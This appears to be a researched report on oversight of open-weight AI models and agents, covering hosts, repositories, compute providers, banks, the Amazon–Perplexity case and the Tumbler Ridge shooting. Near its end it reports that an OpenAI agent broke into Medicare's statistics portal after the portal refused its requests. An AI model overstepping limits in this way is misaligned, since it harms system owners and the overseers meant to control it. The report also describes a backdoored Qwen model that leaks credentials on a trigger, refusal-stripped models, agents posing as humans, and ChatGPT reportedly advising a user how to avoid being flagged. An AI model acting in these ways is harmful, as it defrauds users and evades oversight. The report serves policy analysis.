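In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the US government had considered acting against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of training theirs on the outputs of American ones. Technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which more than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), they included Google and OpenAI, which mostly offer closed models.

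The signatories concede to critics that developers cannot control released weights and that people can make modified versions that are hard to trace, but they oppose a ban. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails. They also warn that relying on a few closed models means a failure in one could have widespread effects. Many of them have a commercial stake because they sell chips, cloud services or products that open models make more useful.

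Anthropic, which sells only closed models, did not sign. In a reply, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He argued that banning American firms from using Chinese models would do little for safety, because people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He called instead for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with controls on chip exports and action against large-scale copying of closed models.

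The main disagreement is over whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more. Hugging Face turned to open models when closed ones refused to help it investigate a break-in, which supports the letter's position. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to guard against everything. The answer may differ by field. A company can often repair a software flaw quickly, but Amodei warns that a capable model might help someone engineer a virus from widely available materials, and that defending against it could take years. The letter relies heavily on the history of open-source software, which is good evidence about software but not about viruses.

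Amodei wants tests to settle such questions. That is sensible only if developers also test tampered versions of their models, which almost none have reported doing. Zhang also quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canadian members of Parliament that current tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." Even good testing only helps a developer decide whether to publish a model, and doesn't let the developer see what happens after release.

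Restricting publication might make models even harder to track. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access alone pushes the problem into places less visible and harder to govern, because people can copy weights instantly. Xu and colleagues could follow a million links between models because people had uploaded the models to a public site. If people traded the same files privately, researchers would know much less about them. This is a good argument against a general ban, but a weaker one against withholding a particular dangerous model, because nobody can trade weights that never left the developer.

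### Whoever holds the weights inherits the controls

Two of the letter's signatories, Microsoft and NVIDIA, have published joint guidance for companies that run open models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* summarises it. A closed model frequently comes with safeguards and security monitoring from its provider. An open model often comes only as files, so whoever runs it may have to add these protections.

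Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend first checking where a model's files came from. A company should use cryptographic signatures to confirm that the files are exactly what the developer published, because testing the model's behavior can't establish this. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery demonstrated the risk by using a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The altered model revealed a software project's credentials when given a particular trigger.

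A backdoor could be worse for the wholesaler than a forged invoice. A fraudster could publish a free model that reads invoices well but pays a chosen account whenever a certain phrase appears. The wholesaler might test it on hundreds of old invoices and miss the backdoor because none of them contains the phrase.

Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend that companies filter inputs and outputs, restrict access, limit the rate of requests and keep people involved after installing a model. They also advise companies to watch for new vulnerabilities and ways of misusing the model, since a retrained version may arrive too late. The wholesaler's most useful control would still be the account-number check, which works equally well if someone has tampered with the weights.

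This division of labour is reasonable for a business that wants its agent to work as intended. The wholesaler will bear the loss, so it has a reason to install the controls, although a small firm may not know how. A criminal who downloads the same model can use the same controls but will leave them off. Oversight then has to come from somebody else, such as the company renting out the hardware, the site distributing the weights or the bank that receives the payment request.

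## Who can oversee a system that no deployer runs

In arrangement 3, an inference host runs the wholesaler's model, so the model still has a deployer, contrary to the claim that nobody takes the developer's place after open release. Chan and colleagues were more concerned about people who run a downloaded agent themselves, on hardware they own or rent. They also describe users who assemble an agent from several companies' systems, where no single system looks important enough for its deployer to watch closely. A criminal could choose either setup to avoid notice.

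People who run an open model themselves usually still depend on companies. They download the weights from a hosting site, they may rent the hardware, and their agent has to deal with banks, shops or websites to do much for them. None of these companies set out to oversee AI systems, and how much they can see of what the system does varies a great deal.

### Companies that host open models

An inference host comes closest to filling the developer's oversight role. Every prompt and reply passes through its servers, so it could screen requests, keep logs, and limit or ban a customer, much as Anthropic does with Claude. It could also stop offering a model that turned out to be dangerous, although the weights would still be available elsewhere.

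Cost gives many users a reason to choose a host instead of running a model themselves. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI (the Royal United Services Institute), estimates that the hardware for a leading open-weight model released in July 2026 would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. A small wholesaler wouldn't spend that much to have its invoices read, and few lone fraudsters could afford it.

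Hosts are therefore well placed to monitor, but the main ones show little sign of doing so consistently. RUSI reviewed the published documentation of Together AI, Fireworks AI, Groq, DeepInfra and Novita AI, and found that none documented a mandatory safety classifier that screened every prompt and output. Where hosts offered classifiers, customers generally had to configure them, call them separately or build them in. The review can't rule out checks that hosts don't document, but someone looking for an unmonitored host can read the same documentation.

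Someone banned by one inference host can sign up with another that offers the same model, whereas someone Anthropic bans from Claude has to find a reseller or open a false account. A host that screens strictly may also lose honest customers, such as security researchers whose work looks like an attack. RUSI points out that nothing compels hosts to run classifiers, although standalone ones are available. A law could require them to, but it would bind only hosts in its jurisdiction.

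The obstacle is mostly willingness, since much of the technology exists. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of governing AI systems in use and found that 15 already had commercial technology behind them at a major provider. But the methods were adequate only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability, and none was adequate against a deployer with a state's resources. The ratings are one researcher's judgment, though a second person independently rated seven of the methods and agreed exactly on five.

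### Sites that distribute the weights

A model repository such as Hugging Face records what people upload, how they describe it and how often others download it. It can delete a model, restrict who may download it or attach a warning. It cannot monitor what anyone does with the files afterwards, and deleting a model doesn't remove the copies that people already have.

Model-hosting sites face growing pressure to use this control against models that have been altered to remove their refusals. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism found more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face in autumn 2026 that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. Altered versions of popular models appeared within three days of the originals. The organisation tested more than 130 models with requests that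 a terrorist might make. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for refusing them, and a version with its refusals removed scored about 3.

The test measured whether a model produced what the tester asked for, but not whether a person could have acted on it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models. The findings therefore show that such models are easy to get, but not that they have caused harm.

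Tech Against Terrorism wants public repositories to ban the stripped models. Yacine Jernite, who leads work on machine learning and society at Hugging Face, told CBS News that the company moderates continuously and acts on content that breaks its policies. But Jernite said some of the recommendations are incompatible with open research. Jernite also argued that a model without refusals isn't necessarily harmful, and cited the company's use of open models to investigate its own break-in.

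A ban on hosting models with their refusals removed would have some benefit, but a limited one. Removing refusals takes only minutes, so anyone who knows how would download the original model and do it themselves. The ban would mainly stop people who can use a finished model but can't alter one, and these may include some dangerous people. It would also hinder researchers and defenders, and some of the traffic would move to sites that nobody moderates.

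A ban would also have to identify the right models. If Hugging Face searched for words such as "uncensored", uploaders would stop using them. Testing would work better and may be affordable, because the head of Tech Against Terrorism put the cost of its benchmark at $500. A repository could test the most popular uploads, although a low score would not settle whether a model has legitimate uses.

Repositories can do more for people whom a model deceives than for users of stripped models, because people who have been deceived want to be warned. Once a user reports a model with a backdoor, the repository can delete the model and, if it keeps a record of downloads, warn everyone who downloaded it.

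### Companies that rent out the hardware

Chan and colleagues think compute providers could help oversee large deployments. Someone who runs a vast number of agents can have a large effect, and the deployment is hard to hide because it uses so much hardware. Businesses also usually rent their computing. A provider that noticed a customer running agents on a large scale could ask for proof that the customer had identifiers, monitoring or logs in place.

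In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer rules for compute providers, modelled on those that require banks to establish who they are dealing with. As Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the proposal, the provider would verify a large customer's identity, ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose. It would then count the customer's chip-hours (one chip-hour is one processor running for one hour) and raise warnings as the total approached a limit set in the rules. It wouldn't need to read the customer's data or code.

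In 2024 Heim and other researchers developed the idea further, arguing that compute providers could secure systems, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce the rules.

These schemes fit training much better than use. The leading open model in RUSI's estimate needs eight processors, which would use about 5,800 chip-hours in a month, while a training run on 10,000 processors would use 7.2 million. A limit set to detect training runs would miss a customer running a finished model, and lowering it enough to catch that customer would also catch many ordinary businesses. Ansari adds in the later paper that a company that trains models is usually large and easy to identify and books machines for a long time, whereas people use finished models through huge numbers of small requests, often generated by software.

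The 2026 findings on feasibility are mixed:

| Method | What the provider would do | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Use the data it already collects on processors, hours, power and network traffic | In use now | Covers one provider's customers only |
| Workload classification | Infer from those data what kind of work is running | Usable now if customers cooperate | Nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work |
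| Customer checks | Verify identity, ownership and purpose | Close to ready | A refused customer can go to another provider |
| Counters built into chips | Have the processor itself record or limit the computation | Needs more research | No working prototypes |

Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. This result has little bearing on the purchasing agent, because the classifiers had to distinguish training from other work, and an agent that pays suppliers doesn't train anything. Even if a classifier could recognise that a machine was running a language model, it wouldn't show whether the model was paying invoices or writing phishing emails.

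A US executive order of October 2023 called for American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and for companies to report very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari still counts the order as evidence that reporting through cloud companies is workable, but notes that nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if customers tried to mislead the provider. The order's threshold for reporting models also concerned training, as does the EU's threshold for models that pose a systemic risk.

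### Getting around the customer checks

The simplest way to avoid a provider's scrutiny is to divide the work. A customer close to a limit at one company can rent the rest of the computing power from another, perhaps in a different country, and neither company will know the total. This is easier with agents than with training, because the processors in a training run have to exchange data constantly, which favours putting them in one place, while a thousand agents can be spread across many locations.

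A compute provider's customer checks may also miss the person misusing a model. RUSI notes that inference hosts often rent their processors from a third party. That compute provider can verify the host but has no direct dealings with the host's customers. If a fraudster uses an open model on a rented service, the company that owns the hardware sees only heavy use by a legitimate AI company.

With confidential computing, the processor keeps a customer's data encrypted in memory and works on it in a protected area that the cloud provider can't read. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this, but it means that a provider that sees suspicious billing records can't inspect the content behind them. The same technology could help with oversight, because the hardware can certify which program is running. A customer could in principle prove that its agent runs behind an approved monitor,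 as Chan and colleagues suggest a provider might demand, without showing anybody its data.

Heavy users also have a financial reason to stop renting compute. By RUSI's figures, seven or eight months' rent would pay for the hardware, not counting electricity and staff. An operator that buys its own hardware no longer has a compute provider. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after developers publish a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Sales of the most advanced processors are an obvious candidate, unlike sales of laptops.

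Small models are the hardest to oversee, and they are improving. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a small model can make up for some of its weakness by using more computing on each question. In one example, this allowed a Qwen model with about four billion parameters to match OpenAI's larger o3-mini. Renting the extra computing leaves a larger trace in billing records, but a patient user can run the model on their own computer and leave no such trace. Tech Against Terrorism used a laptop to run one of the stripped models it had found, and the model complied with dangerous requests.

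Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, conclude that governing the cloud should supplement rules on models, and that society also needs to become more resilient to misuse. It is sensible to treat oversight by compute providers generally as a supplement. They can usefully detect someone running agents on an industrial scale, but they are unlikely to notice one dishonest agent. Their checks also burden honest customers, and because a handful of companies dominate the market, close monitoring by them would amount to monitoring much of society.

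### Services that turn unidentified agents away

An agent running on a laptop may be invisible to everyone else until it acts. To pay an invoice, for example, it must send an instruction to a bank, which receives that instruction wherever the model runs. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that outside services make access conditional. A bank could refuse agents that have no identifier from a deployer it trusts, or require the identifier to confirm that the agent has permission to make payments. People who wanted their agents to be useful would then have a reason to adopt identifiers, even if no developer or host required them to.

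The service has information only about the requests it receives, but it can do more with them than a compute provider can with billing records. It can reject one payment and accept the next, set a limit, ask a human to confirm, or close an account.

An agent can avoid the condition by passing as a person. If the bank's API asks for an identifier, the agent can instead log in to the bank's website with the customer's password and click the buttons. Chan and colleagues consider two responses. Services could develop better ways to detect disguised software, such as improved versions of the puzzles that websites already use to keep out bots, or they could require proof of human identity for risky actions. Both are likely to get harder as agents improve, because an agent might solve the puzzles or use forged or stolen identity documents. The Indonesian account holders who completed identity checks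 for strangers show that a real person's proof of identity can also be bought.

Chan and colleagues' one reason for optimism was that an API is usually easier for an agent to use than a website. An honest business will probably accept an identifier in return for a reliable connection. Services still have to deal with agents whose makers or users don't want to declare them, and a lawsuit has begun to show what services can do about them.

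### Amazon and Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer and has an optional assistant that can shop for the user. When someone asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon therefore receives requests from a customer's browser and has no direct contact with Perplexity.

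Amazon told Perplexity both before and after the launch that Perplexity's AI assistant could not use the store. The dispute centred on Perplexity's decision not to send a user-agent string that would have shown when a customer had activated the assistant and so let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately altered the string after Amazon first blocked the assistant.

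Amazon sued Perplexity over its AI shopping assistant in November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, mainly an anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, lifted that order on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider whether agents acting for users may lawfully access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

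In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026), writing for the three judges, reasoned that the law punishes a person who gains entry to a computer without authorisation. The assistant is a tool and not a person, and the user gained access with its help. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's, and receiving screenshots and returning instructions did not count as entry. The judges were also wary of reading a criminal law broadly, because customers who used the assistant might then have faced prosecution for helping Perplexity.

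The decision is narrow. Smith left open whether Perplexity might have enough control over the assistant on other facts, and whether it could be liable on other grounds, such as for a civil wrong. The ruling also doesn't prevent Amazon from controlling access through its terms of service with its customers.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract than on hacking law, and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December the judge cut parts of the amended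 lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead. No court has yet made a final decision on who is right.

In September, Amazon began to block Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Customers who used Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaching the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to collect customers' login details. Meta had already stated that Muse can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. About three weeks after the block began, Meta started signing some of Muse's requests, but it hasn't said whether the block was the reason.

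Amazon could evidently recognise an agent that it says does not identify itself, but it is one of the best-equipped companies in the world. A small supplier's web shop would struggle to do the same. The legal route may be even less useful against an open-source agent on a user's own computer. There may be no company like Perplexity behind it, and Smith's reasoning that the user is the one gaining access fits this case better, so a service would mostly have to enforce its terms against its own customers.

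The dispute also shows that customers can lose the ability to shop with the agent they choose. Amazon sells AI agents of its own, and Perplexity claims that Amazon wants people to see its advertising. Amazon replies that apps which buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a shop's decision not to take part. Amazon may be right and also have a commercial motive, because shops can use the same identifiers that help banks stop thieves to block a competitor's agent.

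### Who would certify an agent

If banks accepted only agents from a few large deployers, they would reject the wholesaler's agent in arrangement 4 because the wholesaler runs it itself. The wholesaler might have to switch to a hosted product it doesn't want, perhaps one that works badly in its language. Chan and colleagues propose open-source software that lets people add identifiers to their own agents, and independent bodies to certify them.

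Chan and colleagues take as their model the system that certifies websites. When a browser opens a secure connection, the site presents a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that the browser trusts. Many sites once had to pay for certificates, but Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority, made them free and automatic. Its software checks that the site's operator controls the web address, for example by having them place a particular file there, and then issues the certificate. Chan and colleagues credit Let's Encrypt with a large part in the spread of secure connections.

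An equivalent for agents could be cheap enough for the wholesaler to use, but Let's Encrypt can be free and automatic because it confirms only that someone controls an address, which software can check in seconds. It doesn't establish that the operator is honest, and fraudulent websites have certificates too. A similar certificate for the purchasing agent would give the bank little more information than a Web Bot Auth signature does.

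A bank might reasonably want more, such as proof that the operator is a real company and keeps logs. Someone would then have to inspect the company repeatedly, which costs money. Trustworthy certificates are therefore likely to be expensive, so the best compromise may be to ask for them only where the stakes justify the expense. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with high-risk services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, and with businesses, especially large ones, before private individuals.

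They also suggest an alternative to refusal, in which courts or regulators would consider whether users who run their own agents had adopted the measures. The wholesaler could then run its agent without a certificate but would be in a weaker position if the agent harmed someone.

### Police powers over open models

Companies can choose not to investigate, and most can't compel anyone to answer questions. The police can, but it is unclear how far their powers reach when a suspect uses an open model. Most of the criminal use documented so far involved closed models, whose hosts were able to find and report it. RUSI urges the UK government to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to open models before criminal use of them becomes routine. It also wants policymakers, law enforcement and researchers to use that time to build relationships, guidance and technical capabilities.

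The main UK surveillance law, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, covers intercepting communications, obtaining data about them and gaining access to computers. Its duties to help the authorities fall mainly on telecommunications and postal operators. An inference host answers prompts and doesn't carry messages between people, so it isn't obvious how the Act applies to it.

Investigations get harder as fewer companies are involved in running the model. If a suspect uses an inference host, investigators can ask for prompts and account details, provided that the host kept them and is in a country that will cooperate. If the suspect rents hardware, the compute provider may have a name, a payment record and hours of use, but usually not the prompts. If the suspect runs the model at home, investigators have to seize the computer or get into it remotely, so they must first identify the suspect by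 some means other than tracing the model's use.

Legal powers are therefore a weak way to discover misuse on private machines, but a useful way to prove it. They also work best if hosts have kept records, so a government that clarified its powers without asking hosts to log anything might find no records to obtain.

### The forged invoice in arrangements 3 and 4

The wholesaler's loss is an example of a change that RUSI describes in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*. Fraudsters no longer have to deceive a person if they can deceive the AI that acts for one, and regulation has not caught up. In RUSI's example, the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley lost its website after it went into administration, and fraudsters set up copies. ChatGPT included some of the copies in its answers to shoppers. Those shoppers could still look at the site before they paid, but the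 purchasing agent read the invoice and sent the money, so no person had a chance to check first.

The two open-weight arrangements differ in who had any information about the payment.

| Outside party | What it had in arrangement 3 | What it had in arrangement 4 | Could it have held back the payment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference host | The text of the invoice and the model's payment request | Not involved | Yes, by withholding the model's reply, but it had no reason to |
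| Model repository | A record of a download, probably by the host | A record of a download, probably by the wholesaler | No |
| Compute provider | The host's usage records, if the host rents its hardware | Nothing, unless the wholesaler rents hardware | Only by shutting down the machines |
| Bank | The payment instruction | The payment instruction | Yes |

In arrangement 3 the host had the same evidence a developer hosting its own model would have had, and would probably have learned as little from it. If the host kept logs, it could have helped the wholesaler reconstruct the payment afterwards. The wholesaler should check before signing up whether the host keeps logs, because a host that advertises privacy may not.

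In arrangement 4, no AI company received the invoice. If the wholesaler used an email provider, that provider carried the forged message but didn't know that anyone had paid the invoice. The bank was the only outside party that knew about the payment, and it had never seen the invoice.

The bank had its own history of the wholesaler's payments. If the agent had paid this supplier every month, the bank could see the familiar name next to an unfamiliar account number. Many banks in Britain and the EU also check whether the payee's name matches the name on the account, which might have exposed the fraudster. But that check works only if somebody acts on the result, and an agent with no instructions for handling a warning may simply confirm the payment, where an employee might stop and telephone the supplier.

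The bank therefore needs to know that it is dealing with software, so that it can send the warning to a person. The wholesaler could arrange this by registering the agent with the bank and naming an employee to receive the warnings. If the agent logged in to the bank's website with an employee's password, the bank would mistake it for that employee, and the warning would go to the software that the fraudster had already fooled.

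## Privacy, concentrated power and the duty to act on what is seen

A wholesaler reveals very little by registering its purchasing agent with a bank, but it reveals much more if it lets an outsider read the agent's log, which covers everything the agent did for the business. Besides prices and bank details, the log would show which bills the wholesaler pays late and which employee approves payments without reading them. An AI personal assistant's log might include its user's debts, medical appointments and messages to a spouse.

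Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of what people do, information about an agent may amount to information about its user. That information may also be easier to collect, because one deployer may now hold records of a person's errands that were once spread across a bank, a doctor and several shops.

Privacy law limits what companies may do with such records, and companies have sometimes broken it. In May 2026, Canada's federal privacy regulator and three provincial ones concluded that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent for some of the ways it collected and used personal information, according to Mondaq's *Canada's OpenAI Findings*. The regulators had examined the company's use of web pages and users' chats to train and improve its models. The findings didn't concern safety monitoring, but they give users a reason to ask who checks what else a company does with conversations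 it keeps for safety.

### How much detail, and how many records

Chan and colleagues call the amount of detail in records their granularity, and would limit both that and the quantity of records anyone sees. One way to limit quantity is to release only the records that match an approved search. For records of agents that pay suppliers, the combinations might look like this:

| Detail | A few records, on request | All records |
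|---|---|---|
| Statistics | The share of agents' payments last month that went to new accounts | A continuous feed of figures on every kind of agent use |
| Records without names | One disputed payment, with the parties' names removed | Every payment log, with codes in place of names |
| Identifiable records | The wholesaler's log for the day it paid the forged invoice | Every business's log, under its own name |

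Stein and colleagues suggest data near the low end of both scales. Payment companies already send aggregated data to the UK's Office for National Statistics, and governments could ask AI companies for similar figures, such as usage by industry or region. A government could then learn that wholesalers were handing their purchasing to agents without learning which wholesalers. AI companies might still object, because competitors could use the figures to see where demand is.

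The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets, requires much more detail. Chan and colleagues note that it collects identifying information on traders above a certain size so that it can add up each trader's activity across accounts and brokers. Without names, a trader could hide a large position by splitting it up.

Removing names gives people only limited protection. A competitor who read the wholesaler's payments without the names could probably recognise the business from its prices and order sizes.

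Chan and colleagues argue that anyone given access should get only the detail and records that a legitimate purpose requires. When an investigation concerns a particular user, an independent adjudicator could decide whether to release identifiable records. Someone investigating the forged invoice would need only the wholesaler's log for a day or so.

### Studying use without reading conversations

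Anthropic's Clio produces statistics on how people use Claude without having staff read the conversations. A language model goes through each conversation and notes a few facts about it, such as the task the user wanted done, and leaves out personal details. Software groups conversations with similar notes. The model gives each group a title and a summary, and sorts the groups into broader categories. Clio drops groups that contain too few users or conversations, so analysts see only what many people are doing. This protects users from human readers, but a machine still processes everything they wrote.

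Clio can show that many businesses have started using Claude for invoices, and it can expose coordinated abuse when many accounts send nearly the same request. But the steps that protect privacy also hide rare events. If one purchasing agent paid one forged invoice, the conversation would be grouped with many others about invoices. Someone planning an attack alone might fall into a group too small to report, or look like one of many people writing violent fiction. Clio also can't cover conversations on another company's servers or a user's own machine.

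Chan and colleagues also mention differential privacy, which mathematically guarantees that including or leaving out one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. The analyst achieves this by adding random noise to a statistic, and chooses ε, with smaller values giving more privacy. If ε is 0.1, one person's record can raise the probability of a result by at most about 10.5%. Statistics with this guarantee can't reveal that a particular person is dangerous, because they come out nearly the same whether or not that person is in the data.

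A company that wants to find individual cases therefore has to examine individual conversations at some point. Goemans and colleagues suggest that a cloud company could keep and inspect a log only when a highly precise classifier detects a particular kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. An unusual jump in a customer's computing use could strengthen the case for inspection, unless the customer was verified and the jump fitted its known business. Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

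### When a few companies watch everyone

Even companies that handle each record properly can have too much power if they could monitor much of society, as the largest compute providers could. A government could order a few companies to search the records they already hold instead of building its own surveillance system. A thief would have to break into only one company, and Chan and colleagues worry that compute providers may not protect such information well.

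Certification could increase this dependence. If banks' conditions forced the wholesaler to use a certified company's product, that company could raise its prices or log more of the wholesaler's activity, because the wholesaler would lose access to the bank if it left. Governments could press the certified companies for data, and the companies might gain influence over the regulators who set the conditions. Goemans and colleagues note that licensing can also favour established companies over new ones.

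Chan and colleagues propose several remedies, each with weaknesses. One is a data trust, in which users or their representatives would decide who may use their records and for what. A trust could refuse a government's request for a year of everyone's logs, but it would probably be too slow to help with an urgent threat. It might also leave out people who appear in the logs but aren't users, such as the wholesaler's suppliers.

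Voluntary standards would let companies try out identifiers and logs before any law required them, and lawmakers could learn from the results. Chan and colleagues concede that not everyone would adopt the standards, which might reveal nothing about malicious use, since people who want to hide their activity won't volunteer.

Companies could also be more open about what data they collect and how often governments ask for it. Annual counts of government requests would help the public notice a sudden rise. But the counts wouldn't show whether the requests were justified, and they would leave out whatever a company gives the police on its own initiative.

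The remaining remedy is to require identifiers only for high-risk services. This would exempt most people, but serious harm can also follow the use of an ordinary consumer product. In 2026, a shooting in Canada led to a dispute over what the maker of such a product should have done with what it knew.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The conversations described gun violence scenarios, according to the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to BC mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff considered contacting the police but decided against it, and that the company banned the account. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people, five of them students at the local secondary school,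 and then herself.

At the time of the ban, OpenAI referred users to the police only if it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (Seekyoursounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*). The company said it tries not to report too many people, partly because a police visit can be distressing. The law left the decision to OpenAI. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) points out that both Canada and the United States permit but don't require companies to give the authorities personal information in an emergency.

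The ban didn't keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI found a second account linked to her only after the police had named her, according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. The company had used its power to exclude her from its service, but it had not shared what it knew with the police, who could have checked on her.

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa and came away disappointed. Two days later, on 26 February, OpenAI wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, describing changes to its rules. Under the new criteria, Global News reports, a user might pose an imminent risk even if they had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI said it would now refer the account it had banned in June. It also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who return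 after a ban, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026).

OpenAI created the new criteria "several months" before the letter, so they may have been in force before the shooting, although the company didn't tell Global News exactly when they took effect. If they were in force by then, applying them to accounts it had already banned might have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar in time. In March, Solomon asked the company to apply the new criteria to every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

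By September, OpenAI was in direct contact with the cybercrime centre of the RCMP, Canada's federal police, and had undertaken a review of past cases. Solomon's office still thought it "premature" to call these steps sufficient, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*.

OpenAI has resisted some other demands for information. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked in February for details of Van Rootselaar's interactions with ChatGPT and of OpenAI's policies, and ordered the company to produce them in September. OpenAI then challenged the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The RCMP, by contrast, said every company had complied with its own requests.

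The province, survivors and victims' families have sued OpenAI. According to Narcity, *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had also advised Van Rootselaar, through the second account, on how to avoid being flagged again. If that is true, OpenAI would have to answer for ChatGPT's replies as well as its own silence. The courts have not yet decided who was responsible.

Canada's proposed digital safety law, Bill C-34, would require AI companies to reduce the risk of harmful replies and to have procedures for crises involving violence or self-harm. Parliament had not passed it by late September, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026).

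### Where to set the threshold for a report

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, doubts that the law should force companies to report more. He told BetaKit that few people would want Google to monitor emails and report on them, and that a chatbot is not very different (BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). The comparison is strong for what the user writes, but weaker when the chatbot has helped someone plan violence, because an email service only carries the message.

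A low threshold would also produce many false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 10,000 people flagged for violent messages is planning an attack, and that reviewers correctly clear 99% of the others. The police would receive the names of about 100 harmless people for each person planning an attack. Some of the harmless people would be novelists or teenagers showing off, and others would be unwell and might stop confiding in anyone.

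This doesn't show that OpenAI's old threshold was right. To judge it, an outsider would have to know how many accounts the company had flagged and what became of their owners. In *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, the cybersecurity expert Bruno (2026) argues that reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but that nobody can tell whether a threshold works if only the company can examine it. Bruno also warns against assuming that a report would certainly have prevented the attack.

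If Van Rootselaar had used an open-weight model on her own computer, no company would have flagged anything. A reporting duty can cover only what passes through a company's servers, and if people find it too intrusive, some of them, including dangerous ones, may switch to models they run themselves.

### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI faced a different duty to act in Australia, where its own agent had caused the problem. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public product was researching medical spending. When the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests, the agent broke in. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

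Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
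| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have learned of the breach |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and about another four weeks to report it. The delay in finding it is partly understandable, because searching billions of runs is slow. The delay in reporting it is harder to excuse, since by then OpenAI knew whose system its agent had entered. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company for the delay, but that the government had also failed to detect the intrusion and investigators would examine why.

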